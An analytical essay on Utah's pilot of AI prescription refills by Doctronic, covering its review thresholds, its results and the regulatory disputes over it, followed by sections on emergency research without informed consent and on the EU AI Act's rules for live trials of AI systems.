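The two versions would protect patients very differently. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so a count by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system could act alone across the whole list. Under the contract's count, most of the first 250 patients might be renewing blood-pressure pills and statins. The system could then start renewing blood thinners without prior review, even though physicians had reviewed hardly any of those renewals.

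The second phase has caused similar confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10 percent of cases at that stage, but the contract requires it to check all 1,000.

Finishing 250 reviews does not by itself move the trial forward. State officials told the medical board in April that the system must first show "consistent safety". They did not define this, and neither did the contract. Doctronic's proposal names the measures it will track:

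- how often the AI approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy;
- from the second phase, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human;
- in the last phase, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes.

The proposal calls these measures benchmarks but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. The contract would not require anyone to pause the trial if agreement with physicians fell from 91 percent to 80, or entitle the company to advance if it rose to 99. Some of the measures could even reward a worse system. Patients tend to be satisfied when they get their pills quickly, so a chatbot that approved every request could score well on satisfaction.

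A defender of the contract could reply that nobody knew in 2025 how often two physicians would agree about such refills, so any threshold would have been a guess. Officials reading individual cases may also notice a dangerous pattern that an overall rate would hide. These are good reasons to start without a threshold, but they are weaker after several months of data, when the state could have set one for the next phase before anyone knew whether the system would meet it.

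### The medical board's request

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the trial immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without those checks, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

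The complaint about consultation was persuasive because Doctronic's own proposal had described the trial as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told ABC News that officials had effectively told members they had no say. ABC News also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor.

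The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that its members should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting, but invited the board to review the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

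Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle similarly defended the trial by citing "physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase" (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

The officials' answer was adequate for the trial as it stood in April. If a licensed physician actually examines each case, stopping the trial removes little danger and ends the collection of evidence. But the state did not need such an exemption to have doctors approve refills with an AI assistant. The exemption is chiefly useful in the later phases, when renewals go out before any doctor has looked at them, and the officials did not say what evidence would make those phases safe. The board therefore had good reason to want a say before those phases began, although its case for immediate suspension was weak.

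Relations later improved. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state released results from the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

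Out of 100 typical cases, the AI would have renewed 72 prescriptions and referred the other 28. The first physician would have agreed with about 66 of the renewals and asked for something further, such as a lab result, in about 6. Physicians would have found about 19 of the referrals sensible and 9 unnecessary.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. A later count covers a longer period, January through September, when patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published them in October.

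The gap between a quarter and 72 percent may exist because many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation, perhaps when patients failed the identity check or gave up, or because the two counts use different definitions of a completed renewal. But if most people who asked for a refill did not get one from the AI, the service has so far improved access less than the 72 percent figure implies.

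Doctronic prefers to cite 97 percent agreement, a figure that appears to come from a second round of review. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 3 percent, neither was ready to approve the renewal on the information the AI had gathered. This procedure can only raise the score because, as Fierce Healthcare describes it, the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review therefore could not catch renewals that the AI and the first physician had both approved by mistake.

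Doctronic's best-known figure, a 99.2 percent match with clinicians, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription refills. It measures how often the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent of cases. Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz co-wrote the study, which Doctronic cited in its proposal.

### What agreement shows about safety

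High agreement is evidence that the system does not often make gross errors of judgment. If it had often renewed drugs for patients who had just described a dangerous side effect, the reviewing doctors would presumably have objected. The State of Utah also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard, since no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree.

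The physicians' agreement with the AI is not yet a measure of safety, mainly because they judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the chatbot never asked about a symptom, or the patient misunderstood a question, the doctor and the AI could agree on the same wrong answer. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the contract does not require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Someone who sees a recommendation first may be inclined to accept it.

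Agreement rates also count all disagreements equally, although missing a bleeding risk is more serious than being needlessly cautious about an allergy pill. The state has done more than the contract required to address this. Doctronic graded each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk, and about three months into the trial none had scored above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By then neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

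That safety record reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians. As long as a doctor must approve every renewal, the doctor can catch the AI's mistakes before they hurt anyone, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. And 250 cases without an injury would be too few to rule out rare but serious injuries.

Outside testers have also red-teamed the system, looking for ways to abuse it, and found potential weaknesses. The AI office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The conclusion about ordinary users doesn't cover patients who lie about their symptoms to get a drug, and a prescribing service will certainly have some.

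The evidence of benefit was even weaker. In the same update, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence, because it had postponed most such measurements to later phases. It had heard anecdotes about 24-hour service and help in several languages. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. These figures describe the size of the problem, but to show that the chatbot reduces it, the state would have to learn whether people who used it would otherwise have gone without their medication.

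### What the chatbot cannot see

The AI office treated missing information as a serious problem. Doctronic checks a national database of prescriptions, which shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not why, or what has happened to the patient since. A patient's full health record might contain lab results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. Suppose a hospital doctor stopped a man's heart drug last week because it was slowing his pulse too much. The old prescription could still look active in the pharmacy data, and the man might not mention the change.

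In its May memo, the Utah Office of AI Policy decided against requiring access to the full record, arguing that other prescribers often work without one. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug based on their own files, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since by one estimate about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

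The comparison with existing care is fair, and critics of AI sometimes forget to make it. But the office admitted it was incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the customer in person, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The office also conceded that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's refills are for.

As a compromise, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients on the first or second visit to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined both.

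The original drug list included medicines that needed monitoring, even though several clinical experts had reviewed it before launch. This weakens one of the office's reasons for leniency, which was that the list already excluded medicines requiring routine lab monitoring. The same memo proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current lab values on file and see a physician after about 90 days. It also proposed a blood test for people taking the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, tighter limits on steroids, and the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones.

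The episode counts partly in favor of the trial. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the office examined those concerns, and officials later reported that they had removed one drug and strengthened the rules on health records. A company selling the same service with no oversight would have had less reason to respond. Still, a pharmacist could have identified these risks by reading the drug list, and the state could have dealt with them before exposing any patients.

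### Liability, licensing and federal law

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if its errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. Preserving the right to sue does not settle whom a patient should sue or what the patient must prove. A court could treat the chatbot as a defective product or as a careless clinician, and the named prescriber might say she never saw the case. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), but an insurer generally pays only once someone is liable.

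Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic's plans show how this could happen. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hoped to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs once the company had shown that the system was safe. Each change might be sensible, but if Doctronic retunes its AI after physicians have reviewed 250 patients' cases, they will have checked only the earlier version, and the contract does not require the company to restart the count.

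Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks states should license AI clinicians much as they license human ones. In his view, Utah has in effect given a medical license to an AI without the years of standardized testing that doctors undergo. He does not oppose AI prescribing. His proposal would set a common standard that a system must meet before it practices, which the Utah contract lacks. One could object that a medical license certifies broad competence, while a refill system does only one job, which reviewing its actual refills tests more directly than an exam would. State officials have since put a version of his proposal to the medical board as one of several long-term models. It would combine training evaluated by the FDA with a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

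Gerke's point about the acne trial, that a state cannot waive federal requirements, also applies here. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), one critic argued that the AI prescriber meets the federal definition of a medical device, but that the FDA has signaled a hands-off approach to AI. That would leave patients without federal checks or the usual state ones. In 2016, Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation, but only if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. A system that sends prescriptions without such a professional is hard to fit into that exemption.

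Federal drug law is a separate difficulty. Pharmacies may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and Utah's promise of non-enforcement does not grant a license. The company can answer that a licensed human is the named prescriber, which probably explains why the contract protects that person. It is an open legal question whether naming a prescriber is enough when that person has not considered the case. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let an AI system count as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA had authorized it. This suggests that at least some supporters of AI prescribing think the law needs to change first.

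No court has considered the executives' view that the service is state-regulated medical practice, and patients in the trial have no practical way to know whether that view is correct.

### The trial and its successors in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase, although it had told reporters it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By then, the state had begun an independent evaluation to check the data the company's own physicians had produced.

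The contract's twelve-month term ended on October 24, 2026. The contract allowed one extension of up to a year, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before that date. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the trial as running under a state agreement. Most likely, the AI office granted the extension, in which case the exemption could last until October 2027. Officials may instead be counting from January 6, 2026, which the medical board gave as the date of the agreement, but under the contract the term begins at signature.

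Meanwhile, the state has widened the program. Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, has an agreement for prescription renewals that excludes antipsychotics and controlled substances such as benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI must refer the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These instructions are clearer than Doctronic's original promise to refer cases of "clinical complexity", but they apply to individual patients and do not determine when the whole trial should stop.

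In early October the state announced further trials with outside evaluators, in fields such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, signed contracts to test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists the companies Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic and Legion. Three of the new trials could eventually provide care plans and medication with no human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state had about 40 more proposals to assess when it asked the medical board for help.

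Nolla's trial goes furthest beyond Doctronic's because its AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. A refill continues a clinician's earlier decision about the patient, but for a first prescription the AI has to diagnose the patient and choose a suitable drug, with no earlier examination to correct it. Acne is seldom dangerous, so it is a sensible place to begin, though some acne drugs can harm a fetus. Regulators can learn very little from Doctronic's refills about whether an AI can diagnose a skin condition, so Nolla's trial has to be justified by its own results.

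On November 24, the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic describes its central idea, "meaningful review". A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count. By this definition, Doctronic's patients receive meaningful review in the first phase but not the second, even though physicians still look at every case.

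The draft would allow systems that act without such review only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. It would address part of Mello's criticism by treating those who control such a system, including its developer, as health care providers whom patients can sue for malpractice. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. The office has invited comments and describes the text as "not set in stone".

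## Emergency research without consent

Patients in the Utah trial could read a notice and decline before a chatbot renewed their prescriptions, but a person whose heart has just stopped can do neither. Doctors treat such people without consent every day, reasonably assuming that most of them want to live, but this assumption does not justify research as easily as it justifies treatment.

Without research, however, much of their treatment stays untested. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, notes in its code of ethics that emergency medicine often relies on standard interventions that nobody has scientifically evaluated in emergencies. One example is emergency intubation, in which a doctor puts a breathing tube into a critically ill patient's windpipe. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* (Casey, Semler and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 40 percent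 of these patients suffer low oxygen or low blood pressure, and 1 to 3 percent go into cardiac arrest or die. Yet for 40 years after doctors took up the procedure in 1970, nobody in the US ran a multicenter randomized trial comparing ways to do it, and patients got whichever method their doctor or hospital preferred.

US rules had let researchers run some life-saving studies without consent since 1963. But in the early 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, could not fund emergency trials because the Common Rule allowed consent waivers only for minimal-risk research. *A Census of Clinical Trials* (Snyder and Merz, 2022) traces the present rule to this conflict. The FDA issued the rule in 1996, calling it "a narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), and the NIH adopted it too. *Use of deferred consent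 for severely ill children* describes a similar problem in Europe, where an EU directive effectively halted emergency research on children by requiring someone to consent on a child's behalf before research began. A few countries later changed their laws to let it resume.

### The American rule, condition by condition

The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows a review board to waive informed consent only if the board documents that the study meets every listed condition. A licensed physician with no other part in the study must also agree.

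The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, because only then is waiting for consent likely to harm them more than losing the choice. This condition can distort a study. When investigators were planning a trial of two painkillers for injured people, the FDA told them it doubted that pain was life-threatening. Casey and colleagues report that the investigators then restricted the trial to patients who were also in an early stage of shock. This changed the scientific question and excluded most people who get pain relief in an ambulance.

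Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. If a good treatment already exists, a patient who gets anything else loses its benefit. The rule permits placebos, since the usual treatment may be useless or harmful.

Emergency research may proceed without consent only if the patient is too ill to give it, treatment has to start before a legal representative could decide, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. The last requirement prevents researchers from skipping consent for people they might have asked a week earlier, such as patients awaiting a risky operation.

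The trial must offer participants a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other early studies. The risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and what is known about standard care. These requirements are meant to stop researchers from using an unconscious person merely as a source of data.

The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. If researchers could answer the question by enrolling only patients who consent, or whose relatives consent for them, they have to ask for that consent, however inconvenient that is.

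The waiver is meant to cover only the time when nobody can decide for the patient. Researchers must therefore define the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment could still work, and commit to trying to reach a representative during it. If they reach one in time, they ask for consent where feasible. If they cannot, they try to find a family member without legal authority and ask whether that person objects. They report these efforts to the board.

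Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which its patients will come, so that people who might be enrolled can raise problems. The researchers must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. Afterwards they must publish the results and the participants' demographics, so that outsiders can check who took the risk and what resulted.

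An independent data monitoring committee must oversee the trial. Unconscious patients cannot complain or leave, so someone else has to watch for harm.

As soon as feasible, researchers must tell the patient or a representative about the enrollment and the right to withdraw without penalty. If the patient has died, researchers should tell the family. The rule also guards against sponsors looking for a lenient board. A board that refuses a study must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must pass the explanation to the FDA and any other board considering a similar study.

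### Deferred consent in Europe

Under Article 35 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, researchers may enroll a patient first and seek consent afterwards. People call this deferred consent, but the name is misleading because the later consent covers only staying in the trial, not what was done before it.

The European rule covers more kinds of emergency than the American one, because a "sudden serious medical condition" is enough even if it does not threaten life. But it is stricter about risk, allowing only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment, whereas American boards ask whether the risks are reasonable. A new drug with poorly understood dangers would have trouble passing the European test.

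Europe also gives more weight to the individual's wishes. The investigator must certify that he or she knows of no earlier objection by the patient, and anyone who later refuses consent must be told of the right to object to the use of the data. The American rule has neither provision. Article 35, however, does not require researchers to consult a community. In Canada, *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (Peddle, Greene and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar approach for ambulance transfusion studies, in which researchers enroll patients and then notify them that they can opt out.

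### The PolyHeme trial

Northfield Laboratories made PolyHeme, a blood substitute, from human hemoglobin. It carried oxygen and was compatible with every blood type, so ambulances could stock it. Standard ambulance care for a bleeding patient was crystalloid, a salt solution that restores fluid but does not carry oxygen the way blood does. There was therefore a good case for testing PolyHeme at the roadside.

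*Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports the trial's results. Crews randomly assigned 714 injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure to PolyHeme or crystalloid, and took them to 29 urban trauma centers. Doctors there gave the crystalloid patients blood on arrival, but kept the PolyHeme patients on it, up to six units in the first 12 hours after injury, before turning to blood.

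After 30 days, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme group and 9.6 percent of the control group had died. If the groups were about equal in size, that is 13 or 14 more deaths with PolyHeme, a difference that chance could explain. Serious adverse events affected 40 percent of the PolyHeme group and 35 percent of the control group, which chance could also explain. The investigators had recorded more heart attacks in the PolyHeme group, but a committee that reviewed the records without knowing which patients had received PolyHeme found no discernible difference.

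Critics objected to the hospital stage. The waiver depends on existing treatment being unproven or unsatisfactory. That was plausible in the ambulance, but the median journey took only 26 minutes, and the hospital had blood. After patients arrived, researchers were withholding an accepted treatment from people who had not agreed to go without it. Some relatives may also have been there by then, which would have weakened the reason for skipping consent.

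The investigators disclosed this stage in the trial's registry entry, *A Phase III, Randomized, Controlled, Open-Label, Multicenter, Parallel Group Study*, which mentions both the consent waiver and the 12 hours of hospital treatment. According to the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, the designers set the 12-hour limit to imitate places where blood is unavailable, such as battlefields and remote areas. Moore and colleagues concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when a patient needs blood and none is available. A defender could add that donated blood also carries risks.

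This defense gives a reason to want the data, which could help doctors treat soldiers, but it does not show that going without blood was in the interest of a patient in a city hospital. The hospital stage mainly served other people, which the direct-benefit condition is supposed to prevent. The design also did not answer its question well. PolyHeme patients waited an average of 14.1 hours for a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the controls. But the protocol had restricted blood for the PolyHeme group, so the delay was poor evidence that the product worked, and PolyHeme never won approval.

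### The PARAMEDIC2 trial

British researchers doubted a treatment that was already standard. Ambulance crews had long given adrenaline (epinephrine) to people in cardiac arrest. The drug helps restart the heart, but it can reduce blood flow in the small vessels of the brain. Observational studies of more than 500,000 patients had linked it to more restarted hearts but worse brain function, and an international committee of resuscitation experts asked for a placebo-controlled trial.

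Such a trial was hard to run. *Facilitators and barriers to the delivery of the PARAMEDIC2 trial* notes that an earlier Australian trial missed its recruitment target because too few paramedics and members of the public supported it. The British team applied this lesson when planning its training and publicity.

*A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) reports the results. Between 2014 and 2017, paramedics from five ambulance services treated 8,014 adults whose hearts had not restarted after the first attempts. For each patient, they opened a numbered pack of syringes that held either adrenaline or salt water, without knowing which. An ethics committee and the medicines regulator had approved the trial, and researchers sought consent after the emergency.

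| Outcome | Adrenaline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse returned before hospital | 36.3% | 11.7% |
| Alive after 30 days | 130 (3.2%) | 94 (2.4%) |
| Left hospital with fairly good brain function | 87 (2.2%) | 74 (1.9%) |
| Left hospital with severe brain damage | 39 | 16 |

Adrenaline saved about one life for every 112 people treated. But of the 36 additional patients who left the hospital alive, 23 had severe brain damage, and the difference in survival with good brain function could have been due to chance.

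The trial shows the value of emergency research, because crews had given adrenaline for decades without knowing that it would save some lives but leave many of the additional survivors severely disabled. The trial also fits the direct-benefit condition better than the hospital stage of the PolyHeme trial, because experts disagreed about whether adrenaline helped. A patient given salt water instead might have lost a chance to live or avoided a brain injury.

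However, deferred consent let very few participants decide for themselves whether to stay in the trial, because about 97 percent died within 30 days.

### Whether benefit can replace consent

Defenders of the waiver argue that it does not override the patient's decision, because she cannot make one. They say that someone has to choose for her, and that a treatment that may save her life is a sensible choice. If doctors give the usual treatment out of habit rather than because it has been proven to work, the trial may not make her worse off.

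The results of trials run under the waiver make the prospect of benefit look weaker. *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) examined 41 trials with 46,964 patients, 96 percent of whom were enrolled without consent. Of the 24 trials designed to show that a new treatment was better, two succeeded. Many of the treatments were associated with harm, including higher mortality.

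Snyder and Merz later counted 105 trials that researchers had run or planned under the rule. Of the 68 full trials that had ended, 30 stopped early. Seventeen of those stopped at least partly because the treatment looked unsafe or unlikely to work, and only one stopped because the new treatment was clearly better. In one large sample of clinical trials of all kinds, about 12 percent stopped early, usually because too few people enrolled.

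These figures suggest that researchers and boards tend to be too optimistic about the prospect of benefit. They do not show that participants were usually harmed. A trial can miss a modest benefit, a treatment with no effect leaves people no worse off, and stopping a trial early for safety means that someone was watching for harm. Much of the benefit from these trials went to later patients, whom doctors could spare a useless treatment.

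Even a real benefit can't fully replace consent, because consent also lets a person refuse something that would help her. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion that would save her life, and doctors who know of her refusal must respect it. The prospect of benefit is a good reason to think a trial does not exploit a patient, but it can't show that she would have agreed to take part.

### What a community can authorize

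Community consultation has little legal force, which limits how well it can fill that gap. The review board must consider the community's views, according to *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention*, but can still approve a trial that many people dislike. The FDA has never set a required level of support.

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the agency, covering 27 trials and 42,448 people. The answers depended heavily on the question. While 86.5 percent would accept a trial in their community and 73 percent would accept being enrolled themselves, only 58.4 percent approved of enrolling people without consent in principle. Researchers can therefore get a higher approval figure by asking about a trial in the community.

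The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to end up in a trial. Black people made up 16.7 percent of American respondents but 29.3 percent of the patients whose race was recorded at American sites. Men made up 42.9 percent of respondents but 65.6 percent of patients. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to be less supportive, so the published rates probably overstate approval among the people who bore the risk.

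Even with better sampling, survey answers would not amount to consent. If 73 percent of a city's residents would join a trial, the other 27 percent have not agreed to it, and some of them will be enrolled anyway. A majority can legitimately decide many things for a city, such as where to build a hospital, but adults usually decide for themselves what medical treatment they receive.

Consultation still helps to determine what a trial should measure and how doctors should interpret the result. When the PARAMEDIC2 team asked about priorities, people ranked survival with good brain function above survival alone, according to JournalFeed's *PARAMEDIC2*.

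The RSI trial, a recent American comparison of two sedatives for intubation, shows what a thorough consultation involves. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes 789 waiting-room interviews, nine town halls and nine small discussion groups with people who had first-hand experience of critical illness. Black participants in one group told the researchers that they would have to work to earn trust because of the history of research misconduct. The team rewrote its documents for patients and changed how it trained staff to approach families. It reports that 92 percent of those interviewed "agreed with or were indifferent to" the lack of consent, though the figure would be more informative if it counted only those who agreed.

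### What patients and families think afterwards

People who have been through such a trial mostly approve. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) completed 93 telephone interviews with patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site of a trial that gave plasma, the liquid part of blood, to injured patients in medical helicopters. About 90 percent were glad that they or their relative had been enrolled, and 88 percent agreed with doing so without consent.

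However, nearly half of the respondents did not remember that they or their relative had been in a trial, although researchers had to notify them. Nobody had heard of the community consultation or of the bracelet that would have let them opt out, and 8.6 percent said they would have opted out had they known. Almost 80 percent believed that doctors who do research care only about what is best for each patient. This is not true of research, and the belief may explain some of the approval.

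The interviewers then told people that plasma had improved survival, and approval of their own enrollment without consent rose to about 95 percent. When the interviewers asked them to imagine that plasma had made no difference or done harm, approval fell to about 80 percent. Their approval therefore depended partly on the trial's result, which researchers don't know when they decide whether to enroll someone. The sample was also skewed. Only about a quarter of the surviving patients for whom the interviewers had correct details took part, and only nine interviews were with relatives of someone who had died.

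Acceptance of deferred consent varies even more between studies. In the systematic review *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, it ranged from 50 to 95.6 percent even among studies with favorable findings. The three studies in which patients viewed deferred consent negatively all concerned heart attack or stroke. *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* reports that 91 percent of respondents in one low-risk stroke study opposed deferred consent.

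A likely reason is that many people having a stroke or heart attack are awake. *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) points out that the ability to consent is a matter of degree. A frightened man with chest pain may be unable to weigh a ten-page form but still able to say no. The FDA's guidance suggests giving such patients at least a chance to object, and *Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent* (2026) reviews evidence in favor of doing so. Researchers still know little about how best to ask them.

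### The cost of the conditions

Casey and colleagues argue that the emergency rule is too burdensome for trials of treatments already in common use. They compare RSI with PREOXI, a trial of two ways to give oxygen before intubation. A board let PREOXI proceed under a separate consent waiver for minimal-risk research. It enrolled 1,301 patients at 24 sites, took about two years from protocol to last patient and cost $1.5 million. One method halved the rate of low oxygen and appeared to prevent cardiac arrests. The FDA recommended the emergency rule for RSI. That trial cost about $9 million, ran at six hospitals and enrolled its last patient in August 2025, seven years after the team finished the protocol.

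The comparison is not quite fair. RSI was almost twice as large, and its team waited years for a second grant. Casey and several co-authors also belong to the network that ran both trials. Public consultation and disclosure were not the main expense. Lewis and colleagues put them at about $18,800 per site, plus central costs. The requirement to have research staff available at all hours to notify families promptly was a bigger obstacle and kept small and rural hospitals out.

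The harder dispute is about what counts as minimal risk. Supporters argue that if a doctor would have picked one of two standard treatments out of habit, picking at random adds almost no risk. In 2014 a federal office issued draft guidance, still not finalized, that would count the risks of the treatments being compared as risks of the research. PREOXI's result supports both sides. It showed that one group had been getting the more dangerous method, but so had many patients outside the trial, and without the trial nobody would have known that the method was more dangerous.

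The workshop that Casey and colleagues describe proposed limiting such waivers to trials in which patients would be likely to receive one of the treatments anyway, a reasonable patient would have no strong preference between them, and the doctor would be free to override the assignment. An unapproved product like PolyHeme would fail the first condition.

The rule requires public disclosure, but these trials are still hard to find. To compile their list, Snyder and Merz had to search registries, earlier reviews and the FDA's files, and write to 99 researchers, about a third of whom never replied. If specialists struggle to find these trials, the people enrolled in them have little chance of learning about them through public disclosure.

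### Replacing consent and limiting risk

The conditions of the American rule do three different jobs.

| Job | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Confine the waiver to cases of need | Life-threatening situation; consent not feasible; research impracticable otherwise |
| Replace part of what consent does | Efforts to reach a representative; a relative's chance to object; community consultation; public disclosure; later notice and the right to withdraw |
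| Limit risk | No satisfactory existing treatment; early studies; prospect of direct benefit; reasonable risks; data monitoring committee |

Direct benefit belongs with the limits on risk because a board can judge it without knowing what the patient wants, although people often treat it as a substitute for consent. Among the actual substitutes, only a representative's decision, a relative's objection or the patient's own opt-out can prevent a particular person from being enrolled. Consultation and disclosure help only if they reach people in time to use one of these options, and in Pittsburgh they reached none of those interviewed.

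Doing well on one group of conditions cannot make up for failing another. The PolyHeme investigators sent the FDA almost 3,000 survey responses from the public, but that consultation could not make up for patients going without blood in the hospital. Similarly, a lower risk can justify a shorter consultation or a simpler notice, but it cannot justify enrolling someone who is wearing an opt-out bracelet.

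## Testing AI on people who have not consented

Emergency researchers may skip consent because their patients cannot give it. Most people whom an AI system scans, scores or argues with could be asked, so testing a system on them without consent needs a different justification. Testers usually say that there are too many people to ask, or that people would behave differently if they knew about the test. The European Union's rules for live trials allow only the police to skip consent on such grounds.

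### What a tester must do under Article 60

The EU AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk. One of its lists, Annex III, covers uses such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets welfare benefits and identifying people by their faces. The act will eventually require developers to assess and document these systems before selling them or putting them into use. Most of those duties don't apply to a live trial, which comes earlier, so *Article 60* sets other conditions for it.

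The developer first writes a testing plan that covers the trial's aims, methods, location, duration, population and monitoring. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the trial and its plan count as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognize approval by silence. The presidency of the Council of the EU had suggested 45 days in a negotiating paper, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

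Like the presumption in the American SANDBOX Act, approval by silence makes the public bear the consequences of a regulator's delay, and the European deadline is only a third as long. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, cites delays in setting up national authorities as a reason to postpone other rules, so lawmakers knew that some regulators were not ready. The regulator may still inspect a trial without warning and suspend it later, which limits the damage, but by then people are already in the trial.

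A European trial may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more months without permission, but must first notify the regulator and explain why. Even with an extension, the trial would have to end within a year, whereas a waiver under the SANDBOX Act could last ten years.

The developer must also register the trial in an EU database, oversee it with qualified staff and appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. If another organization, such as an employer trying out a hiring tool, uses the system during the trial, the two must sign an agreement that divides their responsibilities.

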